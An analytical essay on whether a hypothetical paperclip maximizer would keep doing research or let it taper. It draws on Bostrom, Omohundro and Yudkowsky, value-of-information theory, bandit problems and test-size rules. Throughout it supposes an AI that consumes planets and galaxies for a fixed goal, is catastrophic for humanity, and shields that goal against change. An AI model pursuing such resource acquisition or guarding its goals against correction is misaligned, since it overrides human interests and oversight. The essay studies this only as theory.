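# Diminishing Returns to Research for an AI with a Fixed Goal

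## The question and the two answers given to it

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Writers on the dangers of AI use it to show that an extremely intelligent machine could pursue a goal no human would think worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It scores an outcome by adding up the seconds that each paperclip exists over the lifetime of the universe. The score is linear, so the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first and the agent never has enough.

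Such an agent does not value knowledge for its own sake, but it would still do a lot of research, because it would have to learn how to achieve its goal, such as turning planets into paperclips. It is less clear how long the research would continue. The agent might do research for as long as it exists, or it might almost stop once its technology is close to the best that physics allows.

Philosophers distinguish an agent's terminal goals, which it wants for their own sake, from things with instrumental value, which it wants only as a means. Someone who takes a train to visit a friend usually cares about the friend terminally and the train instrumentally, and would skip the train if the friend moved next door. Human scientists tend to value knowledge in both ways, but a paperclip maximizer values it only as a means to making paperclips.

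The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily care about understanding the world. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal. It lists scientific curiosity among the things we cannot assume a superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better than any human) would value. If Bostrom is right, the agent will do research only when it expects the research to lead to more paperclips.

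### Why a paperclip maximizer does science

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard account of why research is useful to an AI with a fixed goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including tendencies to improve themselves and to use resources efficiently. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm, it plays better in every game from then on, or as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, put it, it has "better performance forever". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained that an efficiency gain takes resources to discover and install only once, but benefits the system for the rest of its life. The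 earlier the gain arrives, the greater the total benefit, so an agent with billions of years of production ahead of it has strong reason to begin with research.

Bostrom extends the point to nearly any goal. At its simplest, better technology turns given inputs into valued outputs more efficiently. The paperclip maximizer's inputs are matter and energy, and we can call its methods of gathering them and making them into paperclips its conversion technology. Better thinking also helps because it improves every later decision, including decisions about what to study. Bostrom argues that an agent would put a very high value on improving its own mind if its goals were more or less unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes. The paperclip maximizer of the thought experiment meets both conditions.

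Readers who cite these arguments for an endlessly inquisitive machine tend to pass over the limits that Bostrom attaches to them. A new technology has costs, which include the cost of learning to use it and of fitting it in with everything else. An AI without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, or because the development would cost too much for what it brings. Knowledge is subject to the same test, and in the formal theory of the value of information a fact that will never change any decision is worth nothing. Bostrom offers the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it now has less need. (He suggests that academics may have seen something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

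So the instrumental argument explains why research starts but not whether it continues. That depends on how the returns to research compare with the returns to other uses of the same resources. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would do equal good in any of its parts. If one more unit of energy spent on metallurgy would eventually yield more paperclips than one more unit spent on bending wire, the agent moves energy into metallurgy until the two yields are equal. If later discoveries are harder to make or less useful, it moves energy back to bending wire.

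### What it would mean for research to taper

The question "Will it go on researching?" has at least three possible answers. The agent might stop permanently. It might continue indefinitely but spend a smaller and smaller share of its resources on research. Or it might spend a large share, say a tenth, on research forever. Only the first two are tapers, meaning that the share of resources spent on research falls towards zero.

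The dwindling fraction causes most of the confusion, because a tiny share of enormous resources can still be an enormous amount of research. Bostrom describes the agent's expansion as a sphere of infrastructure whose radius grows at some fraction of the speed of light. He notes that resources are lumpy in space, but over large distances the sphere's contents grow roughly as the cube of the time elapsed, *t*³. If the share that goes to research falls as 1/*t*, the total research effort still grows as *t*². When the agent is ten times older, the share is a tenth of what it was and the effort is a hundred times greater.

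If the share falls more steeply, as 1/*t*⁴, research effort shrinks as 1/*t*, but the total amount of research ever done still grows without limit, logarithmically. If the share falls as 1/*t*⁵, the total approaches a finite ceiling, although research never stops. These results hold only while the sphere keeps growing, and Bostrom expects growth to end when the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach. Until then, it may be true both that the agent does more science every century and that science is a vanishing part of its activity.

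### Less thinking, more paperclips

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay mostly about people, predicts that an AI with a fixed goal would gradually do less research. It argues against the idea that any rational agent must share something like our boredom. One argument for that idea is that every agent that learns has to trade off exploration (trying options to find out how good they are) against exploitation (using the best option known so far), so every such agent will now and then tire of exploiting and go exploring. Yudkowsky replies that boredom is only one way of managing the trade-off, and an inefficient one. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and we now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, which a paperclip maximizer would not.

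Instead, Yudkowsky writes, the agent would devote part of its resources to thinking about better ways to make paperclips or to harvest material from stars, and the rest to harvesting and manufacture. Manufacture might begin only after a long period of harvesting. At each moment the agent would use the best method it had found, over and over. Early on, it would put a great deal into preparing for efficient work later. As the search for improvements brought diminishing returns, he expects that "less and less time would be spent thinking" and more of it making paperclips, but he gives no date at which thinking would end. Sixteen years later, in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares imagine a sharper change, in which an AI with a taste for cheesecake explores recipes at length and then switches to production all at once.

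The forecast assumes that useful improvements will become scarce, or take too many resources to find, well before the agent runs out of things to make. Yudkowsky asserts this with little argument, but it has some plausibility. The task never changes, there is a limit to how many paperclips any method can make from a given amount of matter and energy, and each step towards that limit leaves less for the next step to gain.

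But a small gain can be worth a lot when the agent applies it widely. An improvement of one part in a billion, used across a billion galaxies, is worth a whole galaxy's output of paperclips, and an agent might reasonably spend a long time looking for it. How long research stays worthwhile therefore depends on how fast its returns diminish and how much production is still to come. Yudkowsky touches on the second factor when he wonders whether people grow more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use a discovery. That would be a second reason for research to taper off, and it could apply even if there were always more to find.

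### Science as a by-product

Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reads the thought experiment differently. In *Let's make paperclips!*, he grants that the machine would be catastrophic for humanity but suspects that the world it made would be "surprisingly rich". It would need vast quantities of steel, so it would have to find better ways of extracting and processing raw materials, send missions to other planets, secure the energy for them and develop enough intelligence to coordinate all this. He expects "science and engineering on a vast scale", and perhaps play and art to sustain creative thought. He imagines the machines asking, for example, whether there is accessible iron beyond the solar system and whether they could fuse lighter elements into iron economically.

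*Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, an earlier post on LessWrong, takes a similar view. Its main example is an invulnerable alien who rules the Earth for a thousand years and wants only gold. Enslaving everybody in the mines would be a poor plan, because miners need food and shovels, and would dig faster with backhoes, which someone has to build. The alien does best by running an ordinary prosperous economy and taxing it. Number theory is a real example, since its results are rarely of direct use, yet work on it led along the way to RSA encryption. The post limits its claim to optimizers that fall short of superintelligence and still depend on people. It is evidence that a narrow goal can require broad abilities, which nobody in this dispute denies, but it offers little evidence about an agent that already has them.

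Arun's view requires a supply of useful problems that doesn't run out, and his examples only weakly support this. A survey can establish whether there is accessible iron beyond the solar system. It is harder to work out whether fusing lighter elements into iron is worthwhile, but that question also has an answer, and once the agent finds it, it can send it to every factory. Arun offers no timetable and no reason to expect new questions to replace the old ones at the same rate. His "vast scale" is a claim about how much research happens, while Yudkowsky is talking about how the agent divides its effort, so they could both be right. They conflict only if Arun means that research would remain a large part of what the machines do long after the steelmaking and the rockets are as good as they can be.

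Arun does offer one mechanism that might produce endless novelty, which is evolution. The system might keep agents with different software and let them compete. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would come to dominate, and paperclip-making would survive only as a vestige. This may well happen, but these machines would no longer have a fixed goal, so their curiosity isn't evidence about a paperclip maximizer's. The case with a central controller is more relevant. Arun compares that system to a body and its rogue machines to cancers, some of which would take too many resources to remove. The system would have a reason to study these machines, perhaps even after it had perfected its factories.

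Arun also appeals to human history, in which evolution selected only for reproduction yet produced science and music. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that humans pursue science long after it has stopped helping them have children because we came to value for their own sake things that evolution favored as means to reproduction. Bostrom and Omohundro both expect an advanced agent to protect its terminal goal against that kind of change, since a paperclip maximizer that came to love research would make fewer paperclips. The goals of real systems may be less fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that today's language models might, like humans, end up valuing some of their means as ends, and such a model would do research partly for its own sake. The analogy with evolution supports Arun to the extent that goals drift, but a paperclip maximizer's goal is fixed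 by stipulation.

### Why people care about the answer

Some people would welcome a future that belonged to machines. Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim at a "worthy successor" to humankind. Journalists have started to call such people AI successionists. Torres (2026) objects to this label in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* because it hides a larger group who would also see our biological species replaced, but by transformed versions of human beings.

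One attraction of a machine future is that it might be full of inquiry even with no humans left. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) describes two versions of that future. In the hopeful one, robots spread through the galaxy and debate scientific and philosophical questions too deep for us. In the bleak one, a paperclip maximizer does research only when it helps build better machinery for making paperclips. Alexander expects something in between. He observes that some of what we value may come with any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer "will want to study physics", but he thinks music is less likely to survive.

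That observation is a premise about fact, and one can examine it without deciding whether such a future would be good. If research tapers early, the premise holds for an opening period and fails for nearly all the time that follows. To find out whether it does taper, one needs at least rough estimates of the following:

1. What a single piece of research is worth to the agent, given its cost, its chance of success, the improvement it would bring and the horizon, which is the amount of production still to come that could use the result.
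2. How much testing pays before mass production begins, when the agent cannot work out the best design in advance.
3. The shortfall, or the fraction by which present conversion technology falls below the best that is physically possible, and the chance that undiscovered physics would raise that best.
4. How much mathematics remains that would make any difference to production.
5. The point at which further improvements to the agent's own mind stop paying for themselves.
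6. What the agent loses for each year that it studies instead of expanding.
7. How likely rare disasters and the agent's own mistakes are, and how far more research would reduce them.
8. Whether the payoff has a ceiling at all, which depends on the exact goal and on what physics turns out to permit.

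## What a piece of research is worth to the agent

A paperclip maximizer values a finding by how many extra paperclips it expects to make by having it. The general term for this is the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the method in "Information Value Theory" (1966), using an example that *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid, and it must decide how much to pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. If it knew that figure, it could bid just below it, or stay out if the figure was less than the work would cost. Without the spy it has to guess, and it may lose a contract it could have won at a profit, or win one for less than it could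 have charged. The most it should pay is the difference in expected profit between knowing the figure and guessing.

To put this in symbols, suppose that the agent must choose among several actions *a*, and that a study could have several results *k*. Let *P*(*k*) be the probability it gives to result *k* before it looks, and *N*(*a*, *k*) the number of paperclips it expects from action *a* if the result is *k*. Then

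value of information = Σₖ *P*(*k*) maxₐ *N*(*a*, *k*) − maxₐ Σₖ *P*(*k*) *N*(*a*, *k*)

In the first term, the agent sees the result and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick one action for all the possible results.

Suppose the agent has a method, A, that makes one paperclip from each unit of matter. An untried method, B, has a 0.2 chance of making 1.1 and a 0.8 chance of making 0.9. On average B would make 0.94, so without a test the agent uses A and gets 1. With a perfect test, it would use B only if B were better, and would expect to make 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.02. The test is therefore worth 0.02 paperclips for each unit of matter the agent still has to convert.

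If B's good case were 0.99 instead of 1.1, the agent would be as unsure about B as before, but it would use A whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

### The horizon and the decision

The value of the first test is proportional to the horizon. If the test uses up a tonne of matter, it is worthwhile only when the agent has more than about 50 tonnes left to convert. More generally, suppose a project uses up an amount *c* of matter, has a probability *p* of success and would improve production by a fraction *g*. If the agent still has an amount *M* to produce, the project is worthwhile when *pgM* is greater than *c*, so the smallest improvement worth looking for is *c*/(*pM*). Doubling the horizon halves this threshold. As the agent turns matter into paperclips, the horizon shrinks and the threshold rises.

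The value of research also depends on how unsure the agent is. In the example, the test is worth most, 0.05 per unit of matter, when B is as likely to be good as bad, and its value falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. So as the agent learns the answer to a question, further research on that question becomes less valuable. Research can stay valuable only if new questions arise whose answers could change what the agent does.

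It is possible to work out which facts could matter without putting numbers on them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents a decision problem as a network of arrows linking the agent's decision, the facts around it and the payoff. When there is a single decision, observing a fact can help only if it adds to what the agent already sees, and only if what it adds concerns a part of the payoff that the decision can influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves the converse as well: whenever the arrows allow such a connection, there are some probabilities and payoffs for which the fact would be valuable. (They may not be the actual ones.)

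An agent that only wants to make paperclips may still benefit from studying the history of a galaxy it can never reach, if that galaxy holds evidence about how matter behaves in the galaxies it can reach. The benefit ends once the agent has learned the same thing from somewhere nearer.

### Free information

In these examples a test may be worthless, but it never makes the agent worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally when a rational agent makes a free observation before it acts. The observation never lowers the agent's expected utility, which for a paperclip maximizer is its expected number of paperclips. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to two earlier sources, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

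To prove this, let *a*\* be the action that the agent would choose without looking. If it looked and then took *a*\* regardless of what it saw, it would expect to do exactly as well as before. But it can instead choose the best action for each result, which is at least as good as *a*\*. Averaged over all the results, its expectation can't be lower, and it is higher unless one action is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation in the United States. If each state had the tax regime that maximized its own residents' income, the country's total income would be at least as high as under any single regime.

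Good's theorem doesn't imply that an agent should keep learning forever. It applies only to free information, meaning information that takes no money or time and makes the agent miss no opportunities, and hardly any research meets that condition. Even if research were free, an agent that applied the theorem at every step might never act. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can always put off its decision a little longer. A paperclip maximizer that followed the theorem in that position would study forever and make no paperclips. Good's proof assumes that the agent acts after looking, so it doesn't support a policy of never acting. Skyrms concludes that we have to evaluate a strategy for deliberating as a whole. An agent might, for example, set itself a time limit.

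The theorem also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it's dry, he answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. An agent with a vast supply of wire loses little by destroying some of it in tests, but it should be more careful about experimenting on the only star within reach. Since so much research interferes with what it studies, it matters whether the theorem covers experiments at all, a question raised by the title of Pruss (2026), *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*.

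The agent must also expect to respond sensibly to what it learns. In Skyrms's counterexample, a prisoner expects a worm in their brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so they would do better not to run it.

Ahmed and Salow offer a subtler counterexample. You are about to glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and your eyesight is good only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you now think an even number more likely. If the hand is at an even number, you will favor odd. Suppose that for 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, or one that pays a dollar if it is odd. Before looking, you would sensibly buy neither, but after looking you would always buy the one that loses. The example requires that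 you can't tell exactly what evidence you have received, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. A machine could probably avoid the problem by using an instrument that gives one of a fixed set of readings and recording which one it gave.

Other agents create further exceptions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. Skyrms argues that an agent who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, would refuse to look. It foresees that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the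 closed one is empty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can also leave a player worse off in games. These cases matter much more to a paperclip maximizer that has rivals, or that deals with agents able to predict it, than to one that is alone.

A final exception is an agent whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. But the damage may be limited. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes its expected utility under the least favorable probabilities it thinks possible. Free information can have negative value for this agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can keep to a policy of ignoring it.

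Ahmed and Salow think the sound advice here is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and to look first only when looking is a way to do that. This fits the two versions of method B, since the agent's choice depends on the test when B might make 1.1 paperclips but not when B can make at most 0.99.

### When a little research is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing at the margin, even when a large amount would be valuable. This can happen in the version of the paperclip example in which B might make 1.1, if the agent can't buy a perfect test, only one that gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether B is good or bad. The agent will switch to B only if a favorable result makes B more likely good than bad. Since it starts out thinking B has only a 0.2 chance of being good,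 *r* must be above 0.8. A test that is right four times out of five is therefore worthless to the agent, even though the agent would learn a good deal about B from it. Above that point the value rises steadily, to 0.01 per unit of matter for a test that is right nine times out of ten and 0.02 for a perfect one. A longer horizon doesn't make the weaker test worth buying, because its value per unit of matter is zero.

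Radner and Stiglitz's theorem also covers choices that vary smoothly. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain its two main conditions. As the amount of information rises from nothing, the probabilities of the possible results must change smoothly, and the agent's best action must move gradually away from the one it would have chosen without information. For an agent setting the temperature of a furnace, small changes near the setting it thinks best hardly affect output, so information that would lead only to a small adjustment gains it almost nothing. Typically, an adjustment a tenth as large brings a hundredth of the gain. If such information is worth having at all, its returns must increase over some range before they diminish. Buyers will therefore avoid small quantities of it and will tend to specialize in producing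 it.

So there is some research that the agent will never start. A small study may be too weak to change its decision, while a thorough one uses more resources than the answer is worth. But this hinders small studies more than large programs. Suppose there are two independent tests of B, each right four times out of five. Either one alone is worthless, but if both are favorable, the probability that B is good rises to 0.8 and the agent switches. The pair is worth almost 0.01 per unit of matter, and the agent needs the second test only if the first is favorable, which happens about a third of the time. An agent that evaluated each test separately would run neither, so an agent with a long horizon should evaluate the whole program, and would often find it worth running.

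The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz pointed out. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the agent should expect its beliefs to move. If the agent always gets the most useful experiment of a given size, even a little information is worth something, and returns never increase after that. If it gets the least useful one, a little information is almost always worth nothing.

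In the paperclip example, the agent might find an experiment that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of settling the question and otherwise gives no answer. That experiment would be worth a hundredth as much as the perfect test, or 0.0002 per unit of matter, which could be a great deal over a long horizon. A superintelligence able to design its own experiments would probably run into Radner and Stiglitz's obstacle less often than we do. Their theorem explains why the agent may leave gaps in what it studies, but is weak evidence that its research as a whole will taper.

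### Reasons to know less

Bostrom also points out that an agent might prefer to have less knowledge, and even less intelligence, if storing and processing them takes up resources it could use elsewhere. His sea squirt saves resources in this way when it digests part of its brain. A paperclip maximizer could likewise turn its laboratories into paperclips once it had no important decisions left to make. However, the sea squirt never has to find a second rock, while an agent spreading through space might keep meeting new conditions for a very long time. Storing what it knows might then take fewer resources than rediscovering it.

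Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. This suggests how research could become a small part of a very large system. One laboratory could design the factories for a whole galaxy, and the factories would only have to follow its instructions.

The agent also doesn't need to correct every flaw in its reasoning. In theory, a bookmaker can take money from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom observes that an agent that expects not to meet such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone.

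Besides technologies that would be useless or too expensive, Bostrom lists several others that an AI without rivals might leave undeveloped:

- It might discount the future so heavily that investment seems pointless.
- Its goal might forbid certain kinds of technology.
- It might have made a binding promise not to develop something.
- It might fear that a technology would threaten its own stability, or make the consequences worse if it ever broke up.

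The first two don't apply to the standard paperclip maximizer, which values later paperclips as much as earlier ones and has no objection to any means of making them. A promise would matter only if the agent had once needed to bargain with somebody. The worry about stability is more serious, since a system spread over many stars might hesitate to invent tools that its own parts could use against it. Bostrom also notes that an AI without rivals would lack one of our reasons for developing technology, which is to win arms races.

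### Curiosity and calculation

In the cases so far, the agent knows its questions and roughly what the answers could be. But people have also made useful discoveries by investigating oddities for no particular purpose. One might think that only a mind that enjoys finding things out would do this, and that a superintelligence without curiosity would therefore give itself some.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. They agree that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge is often useful in ways that are hard to foresee. But they say that a mind can estimate the value of information and pursue it without delighting in discovery, just as a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them.

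In their hard case, you notice an odd-looking patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it important, but you dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure. It is difficult to see how you could have decided to dig by calculation, because the textbook formula sums the benefit of knowing each specific answer, and you had no specific answer in mind.

They reply that your curiosity was better guided than it seems. A strange squawking from the bathroom would make you very curious and a discolored patch of ground slightly curious, but you wouldn't be curious to find your hand still attached to your wrist in the morning. Evolution tuned these reactions to what had been worth investigating in the past. An AI could do the same thing deliberately by studying past cases in which information proved valuable for unforeseen reasons and working out which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating.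 It might decide to investigate squawking every time and patches of dirt only when digging takes little effort, then adjust the policy as results came in.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human curiosity is a poor guide to what is useful. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, while students today are often bored by the mathematics that actually explains it. An AI that started out with something like curiosity might therefore replace it with a calculation of what research is worth. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would have no reason to replace the calculation with curiosity, because it would end up with fewer cubes. They think a superintelligence would most likely end up using calculation, though they don't consider this certain.

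I find no gap in this reply as an answer to the claim that a calculating agent must miss the treasure.

It is less clear how well an agent with mature science could estimate the odds that studying an oddity would lead to a useful discovery. Most of its records of such successes would come from a time when it knew much less, and the most important discoveries may have little in common with one another.

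The same method implies that the agent would eventually stop investigating oddities of a given kind. Suppose it begins with no opinion about how often investigating them improves production. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* investigations that all failed, it should give the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If a success would improve production by one part in a million, and each investigation uses a million-billionth of the remaining horizon, the agent should stop after about a billion failures in a row. It would have to start a new count for any kind of oddity it had not met before.

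## How much to test before mass production begins

When an agent can't work out which of two methods is better, it has to make some paperclips by each and compare them. Deciding how many to make is a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. The worse method makes half the paperclips in the test, so a long test wastes matter. But after a short test, the agent may pick the worse method and use it for everything else.

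Doctors and marketers face the same problem. In *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, Colton (1963) asked how many of *N* patients should take part in a trial if the only goal is to give as many of them as possible the better treatment. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) asked the same about a company that sends two versions of an email to part of its mailing list, then sends the more successful one to the rest. Their answers apply equally well to an AI deciding how many units of matter to use for tests before it makes the rest into paperclips.

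### The square-root rule

Let *N* be the number of units the agent has to convert. With either method, output varies randomly from unit to unit, with standard deviation σ. The agent's beliefs about the difference between the two methods' average outputs follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation τ, so it has no initial reason to prefer either method. It tests each method on *n* units, then uses the one with the higher total output for the remaining *N* − 2*n*.

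An agent that knew the better method from the start would expect to make τ/√(2π), or about 0.4τ, more per unit than one that chose at random. Testing forgoes this advantage on 2*n* units. The agent may also pick the wrong winner, and if the test is large, this risk removes a fraction of about σ²/(*n*τ²) of the advantage on all the other units. The total expected loss is therefore about

0.4τ × (2*n* + *N*σ²/(*n*τ²))

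A larger test raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*n* = (σ/τ)√(*N*/2)

Suppose σ = τ. If *N* is 2 × 10¹², the agent should test a million pairs, or a millionth of its production. If *N* is 2 × 10²⁴, it should test 10¹² pairs, or 10⁻¹² of its production. The horizon is a trillion times longer, but the agent does only a million times more testing. So with a longer horizon, the agent should do more research in total but spend a smaller share of its resources on it.

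The agent is also less likely to settle on the worse method when the horizon is longer. The chance is about one in 2,200 with the shorter horizon and about one in 2.2 million with the longer one. Most of these mistakes happen when the two methods are almost equal, so the agent loses very little by them.

Feit and Berman point out that ordinary statistical practice is a bad guide to how much to test. A conventional test is designed to establish that a difference is real, and the number of observations required grows with the variance of the data, σ², regardless of how many customers there are. With noisy data, that number may exceed the number of customers a company has. A paperclip maximizer doesn't need to establish that a difference is real, because if it can't tell two methods apart after a reasonable test, it can use either.

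The formula is an approximation for long horizons, and the exact answer is never larger than the one it gives. Colton found that a trial should include less than a third of the patients, no matter how noisy the results are or how little the doctors know beforehand.

The rule does not count the resources needed to invent the second method and build the equipment to test it. Even a perfect test that used no matter would gain only 0.4τ*N* paperclips on average, so the agent should not develop a second method if developing it would use up more than that. As technology improves, new methods will probably differ less from old ones, so τ will shrink. At first this makes tests longer, because smaller differences are harder to detect, but eventually new methods are not worth developing.

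Colton took *N* to be finite because no choice of treatment lasts forever, since a new drug will be ready for testing after some years. For a paperclip maximizer, *N* covers all remaining production only if no better method will turn up. If a promising rival appears after every 2 × 10¹² units, the agent should run a new million-pair test each time, and testing will take up a millionth of production indefinitely. The share of production used for testing therefore falls towards zero only if rivals appear less and less often relative to production, or stop being worth testing.

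### If the agent can change its mind

So far the agent has fixed the size of its test in advance and then committed itself. It could instead check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Colton found that this improved the expected gain by about 25 percent when the horizon was short or the data very noisy, and by about 12 percent at the longest horizon he tabulated for this comparison. Feit and Berman found that a single test of the right size does nearly as well as a popular method that adjusts throughout.

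An agent that never commits to one option can keep testing forever, so it must decide how often to test. Lai and Robbins (1985) gave the classic answer in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They studied the "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which a gambler chooses among the arms of a slot machine, each paying out at its own unknown rate. They proved that any rule that does well whatever the rates are must keep trying each inferior arm, but that the number of trials needs to grow only as the logarithm of the total number of pulls. If payouts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an arm that pays Δ less than the best on average needs about (2σ²/Δ²) ln *n* trials in *n* pulls.

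For a method that is worse by σ, this comes to about 57 trials in the first 2 × 10¹² units and 112 in the first 2 × 10²⁴. A method that is worse by a thousandth of σ gets a million times as many trials.

The agent can't stop testing, because if it gave up on a method after, say, a hundred trials, there would always be some small chance that it had dismissed the better one. Its expected loss would then grow in proportion to the amount it went on to make. Lai and Robbins's rule mostly uses the method with the best average so far. It tries another method again whenever an optimistic estimate of that method, which rises slowly as production continues, reaches that average.

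Research here tapers off but never ends, because the rule is required to work well in every case. A paperclip maximizer only wants the most paperclips on average, given what it believes, so it may do better to stop. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows that a shopkeeper who experiments with prices in the best possible way can still end up charging the wrong one forever. If a run of bad luck makes the better price look worse than it is, the shopkeeper stops charging it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

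Rothschild's result depends on two conditions that may not hold for a paperclip maximizer. The shopkeeper discounts the future, so even a permanent improvement has limited value today, and sales at one price reveal little about sales at another. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied options whose average payoffs all depend on a single unknown number. The best policy for that problem eventually settles on the best option, even with discounting, because the agent can learn about abandoned options from the ones it still uses. Methods of making paperclips all obey the same physics, so they are probably more like these options than like independent slot machines.

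### Many candidates and rare large gains

An agent will usually have far more than two methods to choose from, so it must decide whether to test a few thoroughly or many quickly. The right choice depends on how much better the best methods are than the rest.

In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied this decision at companies that try out website changes on a random sample of their users. If very large gains are rare enough that the average cube of the gain is finite, a company should run a few big tests. If the gains have a fatter tail, so that a handful of ideas account for most of the total benefit, it should run many small tests, because even a small test will reveal an enormous improvement.

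The economists then looked at about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the average test involved some 20 million users. The distribution of gains had such a fat tail that even its variance appeared to be infinite. They concluded that Bing should test more ideas on fewer users each. When the tail is this fat, the first few observations are the most valuable, so Radner and Stiglitz's argument against small studies doesn't apply.

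Azevedo and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of testing. The shape of the tail also affects how much testing to do, which matters for an example in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It has a billion galaxies, and it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once the expected gains from more testing had become infinitesimal, it would turn the other galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. They add that it could use the same galaxy it tested cheesecakes with to explore every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

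They don't calculate the one-in-a-billion share, but it is possible to check whether it is reasonable. A billion galaxies like ours hold very roughly 10⁵⁰ kilograms of stars and gas, or enough for 10⁵⁰ one-kilogram cheesecakes. Suppose that the agent tries *m* recipes once each, that one taste is enough to judge a recipe, and that it makes the best one with everything left over. The best value of *m* depends on how tastiness varies between recipes:

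| How tastiness varies | Effect of trying more recipes | Best share to spend on trials |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, up to a maximum | The best falls short of the maximum by about 1/*m* | About 10⁻²⁵ |
| As a bell curve | The best rises as √(2 ln *m*) | About 0.5 percent |
| With a fat tail, where the chance of a recipe *x* times as good falls as 1/*x*² | The best rises as √*m* | A third |

In the top row, *m* is √(2*N*), another square-root rule. With a bell curve, the share of cheesecakes used for trials still falls as the horizon grows, but so slowly that the agent would use up millions of galaxies on trials. With the fat tail, the share stays at a third however many cheesecakes the agent can make, because doubling the number of recipes always makes the best one about 41 percent tastier.

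So if the value of discoveries stays fat-tailed forever, a fixed goal is compatible with a large, permanent research program. But if paperclip output has a physical limit, the value of discoveries can't stay fat-tailed, because no discovery can be worth more than the remaining gap between output and that limit. Bing's engineers were presumably far from any such limit, so their experience is better evidence about the agent's early research than about its later research.

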